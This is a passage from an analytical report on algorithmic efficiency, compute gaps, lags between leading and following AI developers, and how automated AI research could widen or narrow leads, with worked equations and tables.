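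In the worked example, efficiency triples each year, so its natural log rises by ln 3 = 1.10 a year. A time trend of 1.10 a year could explain all of this growth. So could training compute, which quadruples each year (a log increase of ln 4 = 1.39), if each 1% of additional compute raises efficiency by 0.79%. Research compute grows at the same rate as training compute, so a return to research of about 0.8 would fit equally well, as would any suitable mixture of the three.

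The explanations fit the same past progress but imply different leads. The table shows our own calculations, based on the worked example. The last column shows the ratio just after the leader publishes all its methods.

| Source of the threefold yearly gain | Ratio of effective compute | Follower's lag | Ratio after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free methods that help equally at every scale | 3.0 | 5.3 months | 3.0 |
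| Partly scale, with a2/a1 = 1.2 | 3.7 | 6.4 months | 3.7 |
| Partly scale, with a2/a1 = 1.39 | 4.6 | 7.4 months | 4.6 |
| Entirely scale, with every method shared | 7.2 | 9.5 months | 7.2 |
| Each developer's own research, with nothing shared | 7.2 | 9.5 months | 3.0 |

A ratio above 3 is therefore not evidence of secrecy. If scale explains the entire gain, developers who share everything end up with the same ratio and lag as developers who share nothing. If progress is private, a government could more than halve the ratio by spreading the leader's methods. If both developers already use the same methods, this would have no effect, and the government would need another way to narrow the gap.

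The same ambiguity affects estimates of the return to research. With a2/a1 = 1.39, growth in training compute accounts for a 1.7-fold yearly gain, leaving 1.75-fold for research. Cunningham and colleagues' simple estimate of 1 would then fall to about 0.5. Epoch AI makes the same criticism of existing estimates, but thinks they also understate how fast efficiency has grown, which would make the estimated return too low.

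### Data that could separate the causes

The effect of scale is the easiest to isolate, because researchers do not need to know who discovered what. They would train several generations of designs at several sizes, including some much closer to the frontier, and compare their scaling slopes. They would also have to vary the training data and include later stages of training.

Researchers need periods in which research inputs grew at different rates to separate the effect of time from that of research. One such period may have begun in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, much faster than staff or chips usually grow. A pause in the growth of training compute would also help, because if efficiency kept rising at the same rate, scale could not be the main cause. But estimates of training compute have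 become less reliable since 2024, so outsiders may be unable to use such a pause unless developers disclose more.

Developers could also run experiments themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour instead, and cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but they would separate the effects of staff and compute, which the historical record does not.

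None of these experiments would show whether a method remains exclusive to the developer that discovered it. Testing that requires comparing models that different developers trained with the same amount of compute. These models should perform about equally well if progress is shared, even if the gains from shared methods depend on scale, whereas the leader's model should perform better if progress is private. In the fully private case of the worked example, the follower would need 2.4 times as much compute as the leader to match its model.

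## Evidence on how much progress developers share

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to compare models trained with exactly the same compute, so researchers statistically adjust for differences in compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this for 809 language models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Other researchers measure how many months pass before a follower's best model matches the leader's earlier one.

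### A regression on 809 models

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. The study measures their capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores corrected for lucky guesses. It fits the equation

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where y is a model's score and C its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to it, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

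The period effect is the same for every model released in one of three periods, so it represents shared progress. The developer effect is the same for all of one developer's models and represents the "secret sauce". Whatever the equation cannot explain about a single model goes into the remainder. To read an effect as a compute multiplier, one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score equally:

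multiplier = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)

The last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, has an effect of 0.692 relative to the first, which gives the 7.5-fold shared gain. That is about 3.4-fold a year between the midpoints of the two periods, close to the threefold rate in the worked example. But the middle period already has a multiplier of 7.8, so the estimates show no further shared gain after it, although one is possible within the margins of error. The result also depends on the sample. The coefficients imply a shared gain of 2.2-fold for major developers alone and 51-fold for the larger half of their models.

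A method that one developer kept secret in 2023 and everyone used by 2025 would count toward the shared gain. The study therefore does not show whether shared methods were available to everyone from the start or leaked later.

The table shows the developer effects converted into multipliers, relative to a group of small developers. The ranges are rough calculations from the study's standard errors.

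| Developer | Compute multiplier | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

Nvidia and Microsoft clearly get more out of a given amount of compute than small developers do. The data don't even rule out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose secrets matter most in a race at the frontier, are less efficient than small developers. The study includes few of these three companies' models and relies on estimates of the compute those models used.

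Mertens and colleagues list good data and teacher models among the possible ingredients of a high multiplier, so it need not come from a secret training method. A distilled model counts as very efficient because the equation leaves out its teacher's training. Developers' rankings also change with model size. Nvidia has the highest multiplier in the full sample but the lowest when only major developers' larger models are compared.

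Models from the same developer differ in efficiency almost as much as developers do. After the adjustment for compute and period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The difference is 186 times on the competition mathematics problems that the study uses as a check. Some of these models are specialised, some are failed experiments, and some of the variation is probably due to errors in the compute figures.

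The study estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole period, so it cannot show whether an advantage grows, fades as others copy it, or settles at a fixed size, as Jones's equation predicts. Any improvement in a developer's secret methods ends up in the remainder. The study also omits research compute, and its closest substitute is the average training compute of a developer's models. Developers of larger models appear considerably less efficient, but the estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant. This result does not support the idea that richer developers find better methods, but it is a weak test of that idea.

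### Compute at the frontier

According to the study, compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but its analysis of changes over time is easier to interpret. The best score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The compute major developers needed to score just above 15% also fell over time. Google's Flan-UL2 reached that level with about 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later needed only a fiftieth as much. The table breaks down both changes by source, in log-odds.

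| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, growth in compute alone could account for the entire rise. Below the frontier, shared and private methods contributed about equally and made up for the fall in compute. However, Minitron is a distilled model, so the one-fiftieth figure for its compute excludes the compute used to train the larger Nvidia model it came from.

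The frontier result depends on doubtful compute figures. The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a figure it takes from LifeArchitect.ai and describes as very uncertain. Epoch AI's highest estimates for that training run are 100,000 H100 chips and 165 days. Running at full speed, about 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^27 operations, about a third of the study's figure. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the study's figure, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, still most of the total.

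Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without figures from LifeArchitect.ai, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, and again found that compute mattered most. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10^24, probably because they counted all of V3's parameters instead of the small share it uses for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 to V3. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model would change the slope too, so the true share is unclear. The same correction would make DeepSeek look considerably more efficient than its multiplier of 2.3 suggests.

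Mertens and colleagues leave out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they have no data on the compute these models use while answering. With these models included, frontier progress depends somewhat less on scale, though scale remains the largest factor.

### Catching up and advancing

The compute needed for an old capability falls much faster than would be expected from the study's 7.5-fold shared gain. When the study includes small developers, the compute needed to score 15% falls by a factor of almost 8,000. The data end at most two and a quarter years after a model first reached that score, so the fall exceeds 50-fold a year.

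In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reached a similar figure. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* groups models by capability and estimates that the compute needed to reach each capability band falls 16- to 60-fold a year. One critic thought this overestimated catch-up progress but agreed that the usual estimate of threefold a year is too low, because studies of pre-training leave out distillation and later stages of training. Another concern was that a few unusual models might drive the result, but several bands without those models still gave estimates of 16- to 26-fold.

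These figures describe how efficiently a developer can reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier because the developer can copy. Using the catch-up rate for a follower's efficiency growth, and threefold a year for the leader's, would give absurd results. In the worked example, a follower improving 60-fold a year would overtake a leader with three times its compute within four and a half months. The catch-up rate has to fall to the frontier's own rate as the follower approaches the frontier.

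### How far followers lag

Many measurements of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index and found the last day on which the best model overall was not clearly better. To allow for chance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. It is six months if the open model has to score higher on the index itself.

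Epoch AI's previous estimate of the lag, from October 2025, was three months. The lag may have grown little, if at all, because the average score difference rose only from seven points to eight. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points correspond to about seven months, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, compares American and Chinese models on tests from five domains. It scores the models on a single scale, using a method adapted from educational testing. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. In spring 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

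In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and matched each open model with an earlier closed one that did about as well. By this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind. It was almost seven months behind on a second test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI gives that result less weight because it used fewer networks than short tasks.

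The same model's lag varies by test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the institute's short tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's scale. On the simulated network, it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been at the frontier.

Later measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier.

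| Measurement | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed, many tests | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed, many tests | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed, cyber only | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed, cyber only | 6–7 |

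Companies can keep their best models closed, so the lag of open models doesn't exactly match the lag of any developer. At the country level, Epoch AI puts China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Measures that do not convert the gap into time can make it look trivial. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%". That figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so their zero point is arbitrary and a percentage difference between them means little. With a 39-point lead, the American model would be preferred by voters about 56% of the time.

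Similar confusion followed the Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Kimi K3's win over the best American models in Arena's tests of website programming. On the simulated network, however, CAISI reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall.

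### Changes of leader

The lags are much shorter among the leading American developers. OpenAI's GPT-4 has had the longest run at the top of the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or once every seven weeks on average.

A new leading model sometimes comes from the company that already led. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-5.2 in December. Google led again in February and OpenAI in March, and in April another OpenAI model took the lead. Some of these leads were too small to be certain. GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5, but each score has a margin of error of several points.

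Frequent changes of leader rule out a large, lasting advantage for any one developer, but they do not show that developers share their methods. Under the worked example's assumptions, a company whose rival has 1.5 times as much compute is two months behind if they share all their methods and 3.5 months behind if they share none. In either case, companies that release new models every few months can alternate in the lead, because the follower's newest model competes with one that the leader finished months earlier. The two assumptions are easier to distinguish when developers have very different amounts of compute.

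### A seven-month lag beside a sixteenfold compute gap

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The estimate appears in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). The next table, an original calculation, changes the compute ratio in the worked example from 3 to 16 and leaves everything else the same.

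| Assumption | Ratio of effective compute | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| All methods shared | 16 | 13 months |
| Partial copying (m = 1) | 29 | 16 months |
| Nothing shared | 147 | 24 months |
| *Implied by the measured lag* | *4.3* | *7 months* |

The measured lag is far shorter than the model predicts when progress is fully private, and only about half of what it predicts when developers share every method. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would have to be 3.8 times as efficient as the leader to be only seven months behind.

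The Institute for Progress extrapolated from the past relationship between compute and capabilities and also arrived at 13 months. It then estimated, from evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. In the worked example, 6.5 months of progress are equivalent to a 3.8-fold increase in compute, which fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold. But both estimates rely partly on the same few experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

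ChinaTalk adds that followers save money in other ways, such as by buying training data months later at a fraction of the original price. It also notes that Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming with AI agents, where the largest known distillation campaigns concentrated. This is consistent with copying being the reason for the short lag, but Chinese developers had good reasons to focus on programming anyway, because it is valuable and easy to check automatically.

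The lag may also look short because the compute ratio is too high. The ratio of 16 covers all uses of compute, including the large amount that American companies need to serve their customers. For training compute alone, the estimated ratio varies by model. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and 4 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, although the GPT-5 and Qwen figures are speculative. With AI Futures Project's fivefold ratio of national chip stocks, full sharing of methods would produce a lag of nearly eight months without any distillation.

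Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on the Capabilities Index. xAI's Grok 4 scored lower than both, despite using an estimated 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. Comparing the largest American training runs with the most efficient Chinese ones therefore exaggerates how much compute a follower needs.

Measured lags may be too short because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which would raise the lag from seven months to nine. With a tenfold compute ratio, full sharing predicts a lag of 11 months, so these two corrections would leave little for distillation to explain.

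Developers can also train specifically for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of this difference may arise because outside companies run the open models badly on the private tests. A true lag of 14 months between American and Chinese models would be consistent with full sharing even with a sixteenfold compute ratio. But CAISI's estimate of eight months, and Epoch AI's estimate of seven months on furniture assembly, which developers are unlikely to train for specifically, suggest that the correction should be smaller.

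The lag has stayed roughly steady, but this is little evidence of how much developers share, because all three models predict a constant lag if the compute ratio is constant. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute ratio has not changed much, and that this is why the capabilities gap has also stayed about the same. It expects that American data centres and export controls could increase both the ratio and the gap over the next two or three years.

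Restrictions on distillation could help separate these explanations. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect from its models by 90–99%. If the Institute for Progress is right, the lag should grow towards 13 months as Chinese developers release models trained without that data, whereas it should hardly change if the compute ratio is closer to five. Ahmed (2026) reports in a November article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could grow to nine months. However, Chinese developers may lose access to rented foreign compute at the same time, which would lengthen their lag even if distillation did not matter.

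## Automated research running on each developer's own compute

AI systems now do some of the research that only people used to do. They run on the developer's own chips, so research input includes inference compute, the computation used to run trained models. Research input also depends on how good those models are. A better method lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find more methods. A developer's lead in efficiency therefore gives it extra research input, which the equations so far do not include.

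### The research equation with feedback

The feedback elasticity f is the percentage by which a developer's research input rises when its algorithmic efficiency A rises by 1%. With f = 1, doubling A doubles research input, for example because each chip can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. With f = 0, efficiency has no effect on research input, as in the original Jones equation.

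Research input then becomes R × A^f, and the equation turns into

growth rate of A = θ × (R × A^f)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × R^λ × A^(−(β − fλ))

The feedback has the same effect as a smaller β. It offsets part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Since r = λ/β, the new exponent β − fλ equals β × (1 − rf), and the long-run return to a developer's own research compute rises from r to

r ÷ (1 − rf)

If rf is below 1, the earlier result for two developers who copy nothing still holds with this larger return in place of r:

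ratio of effective compute → k^(1 + r ÷ (1 − rf))

This original calculation applies the formula to the worked example, where k = 3, r = 0.8 and compute grows fourfold a year.

| f | r × f | Yearly growth of effective compute | Long-run ratio of effective compute | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12-fold | 7.2 | 9.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 25-fold | 13 | 9.5 months |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 64-fold | 27 | 9.5 months |
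| 1 | 0.8 | 1,024-fold | 243 | 9.5 months |
| 1.25 or more | 1 or more | Keeps accelerating | No limit | Depends on f |

Most of the increase in the ratio comes just below the threshold of f = 1. Halfway there, the ratio is still only 13. The lag stays at 9.5 months in the first four rows because the follower still repeats the leader's history, with AI researchers as good as the leader's were 9.5 months earlier.

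The ratio of 243 is also a very distant limit. Suppose that the two developers stop sharing methods on the day that AI takes over their research, and that f is 1 from then on:

| Years since sharing stopped | Leader's efficiency ÷ follower's | Leader's effective compute ÷ follower's | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 months |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 months |
| 2 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7.4 months |
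| 3 | 6.0 | 18 | 8.1 months |
| 5 | 22 | 67 | 9.0 months |
| 10 | 73 | 219 | 9.5 months |

The leader's own efficiency rises about a millionfold by the fifth year and more than 10^17-fold by the tenth. Algorithms would probably reach a physical or mathematical ceiling long before that, so the early rows are a better guide than the long-run limit. After two years the ratio is 8.9, compared with 5.2 without feedback.

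### When growth accelerates

If rf exceeds 1, each improvement raises research input enough to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Growth then speeds up even if the developer never buys another chip. With f = 1.5 in the worked example, rf is 1.2. The leader's effective compute is 5.5 times the follower's after one year, 27 times after two and about 250,000 times after three. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite after 3.2 years for the leader and 3.9 years for the follower.

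No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. If efficiency has a ceiling, the leader reaches it first and the follower about eight months later. Their methods are then equally good again, so the ratio of effective compute returns to 3. Even in the explosive regime, where the gap in the equation grows without limit, the widened gap may therefore last only months, though a great deal could happen in that time.

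### Copying while research speeds up

Copying still reduces the gap, but a fixed copying rate becomes less effective as research accelerates. The next table gives the long-run results for the worked example with the spillover term added to the feedback model.

| Copying | Ratio at f = 0 | Lag at f = 0 | Ratio at f = 1 | Lag at f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 3.0 | 5.3 months | 3.0 | 1.9 months |
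| m = 1 a year | 4.0 | 6.7 months | 12 | 4.4 months |
| None | 7.2 | 9.5 months | 243 | 9.5 months |

With m = 1, automation triples the ratio but shortens the lag by more than two months, so whether automation "widens the lead" depends on which of the two you measure.

If rf is 1 or more and compute keeps growing, no fixed copying rate can keep the gap steady. Copying closes a constant fraction of the logarithmic gap each year, while the leader's growth rate rises without limit. With f = 1.5 and m = 1, the ratio is about 9 after two years but more than 1,000 after three. The copying-lag rule implies that the follower would have to raise its copying rate in proportion to the leader's growth rate to keep the gap steady.

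### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Their condition for it multiplies three effects:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term is r, and the other two multiplied together are f, so this is the condition rf > 1.

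They set the return to research at 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (2.72). The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

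Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which corresponds to an f of about 0.56. With r = 0.8, a leader with three times the compute would eventually have about 15 times the follower's effective compute.

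This calculation is rough, as its authors stress, and could be too high or too low. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they use, and it describes engineering tasks, while labour is only one input to research. However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful, so the latest point on the index may be worth more than the earlier ones.

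The threshold is no more certain than the estimate of r. Dividing by the earlier section's range of returns, 0.37 to 2.1, gives a threshold between 42% and 7%. At the low end of that range, 9% would already be enough.

A second way to estimate f, from research spending, provides a check on the first. If developers divide their budgets sensibly, the effect of AI researchers on total research effort equals the share of the research budget spent on running them. With the values that Cunningham and colleagues take from older studies, f is then one to two times that share. If the share is 10%, f is only 0.1 to 0.2. For an acceleration with r = 1, developers would have to spend at least half their research budget on running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but OpenAI's share for internal coding must have been below 1% at the start of 2026, since it then grew 100-fold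 in six months.

The feedback could also fade after a strong start. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, total compute falls by just under half, and improving the process further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The leader's advantage from it would be temporary, because the follower would have the same spurt later.

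METR found something similar in a small-scale experiment published in July 2026. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run, so they're only weak evidence that f falls as developers spend more on AI researchers.

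Methods that depend on scale would also limit the feedback. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping once a developer has too little compute to use them, and capability then grows only with the square of training compute. The leader in the worked example would then have 3² = 9 times the follower's effective compute, however good its AI researchers became. Cunningham and colleagues add that this case may overstate the limit, since researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that suit it.

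### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Developers also need compute to test ideas. If better researchers need fewer experiments, f stays high as AI improves. But if every idea needs its own large experiment, more AI researchers end up waiting for chips, and f falls towards zero.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. An elasticity above 1 means a developer can largely replace one with the other, while an elasticity below 1 means it needs both. They inferred it from how the four companies in their data responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. In their baseline model, compute per employee rose 2.6% for each 1% fall in the relative price of compute, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

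Their other model assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the company's frontier training runs, which lowers the estimate to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates imply very different futures for a leader with more compute. The last column below is this report's own calculation for the worked example, assuming that there is no copying and that AI does all the research.

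| How AI researchers and experiments combine | f | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute | Long-run ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (elasticity above 1) | 1 | r above 1 | 243 |
| In between (elasticity of 1, compute has a weight of two thirds) | 0.33 | r above 3 | 10 |
| Both needed, experiments of any size | Falls to 0 | Ideas get easier to find | 7.2 |
| Both needed, experiments near frontier size | Falls to 0 | Ideas get easier to find | 3.0 |

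In the last row, the leader's larger models need proportionally larger experiments, which cancels its advantage in methods. Better algorithms don't relieve the shortage of experiments, because they raise the effective size of the frontier model by the same factor as they improve the efficiency of experiments. Forethought is more optimistic about workarounds, because algorithmic progress has in the past reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn from a small experiment what will work in a large model.

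Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle this. They have 27 observations, one for each company and year, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. Most importantly, they had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This may be badly wrong, given the later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs. The assumption most undermines the second estimate, because it effectively holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. The baseline is also doubtful, because allowing for training compute changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

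### How much research AI does

Most of the available figures come from the developers. The table lists the main ones from 2026.

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold |
| April | How often Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers | 64%, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025 |
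| May | Productivity gain in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| September | Share of its AI research and development that Anthropic says Claude "leads" | 26% |
| October | Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with its best internal model | About 12-fold |
| November | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relative to 2024–2025 | About 2-fold (1.3 to 3) |

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the September figure. The share of work that AI leads is weak evidence about f by itself, because AI may lead the easy quarter of the work while people remain the bottleneck for the rest.

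Self-reported gains are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, because few people had answered, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly. The 12-fold figure has the same weakness, since it came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system.

The strongest independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

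METR based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three models that Anthropic finished between July and October but did not release. The change is harder to see without such models, and Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos.

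METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, these might have started the acceleration but do not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models, and that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which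 may exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

A simple calculation suggests that the index may exaggerate the acceleration. In the worked example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so doubling that pace would mean 144-fold growth a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year instead of threefold. With λ = 0.4, that would take about 19 times the research input, more than even Anthropic's staff claim. Either extra research effort is less wasteful than the worked example assumes, or the index overstates the acceleration.

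Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model probably did not meet this threshold. In a filing with the US stock market regulator the next day, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. METR had already argued, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of July had plausibly crossed it. The evidence is close to the threshold. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly less than the doubling required.

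Progress could cross this threshold without becoming self-sustaining. In the feedback model, the long-run pace doubles at an f of about 0.86, where rf is 0.69, and a developer that starts using AI researchers moves to a faster but steady pace. Outsiders would need to see whether the pace keeps rising when the developer's chips and staff do not to distinguish this from a runaway acceleration. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

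### Faster progress and relative leads

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the result is almost no evidence about Anthropic's lead over anyone else. In the worked example with free sharing, the follower is 5.3 months behind. If the leader doubles its pace for a year, the lag could shrink or grow, depending on the follower's pace. If the follower also doubles its pace, the ratio stays at 3 and the lag falls to 2.7 months. If the follower continues at its old pace, the ratio rises to 36 and the follower would need 17 months to reach the leader's new level.

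Limited evidence suggests that other developers are speeding up too. OpenAI's internal coding grew quickly in the first half of 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google manager had described early signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, in September. No independent group has published a study of these companies comparable to METR's.

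No large gap had opened by the end of the year either. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 30 November essay that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But comparisons of released models leave out internal models, where METR found the acceleration.

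Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that it sees some of its progress as private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, competitors lack some of Anthropic's methods but could copy them once they learned what they were. He also called the information commercially sensitive, but a company has reason to say this even about methods its rivals already use.

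### Can a temporary lead become durable?

In 2025, Amodei argued that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", a line that Whitfill and Wu quote. Others have used this argument to explain why the United States should stay ahead of China until research is automated.

To test this, suppose the leader has no more compute than the follower but starts with methods that are twice as efficient, and neither copies the other. This original calculation shows how the efficiency ratio changes.

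| Years | f = 0 | f = 1 | f = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | About 500 |

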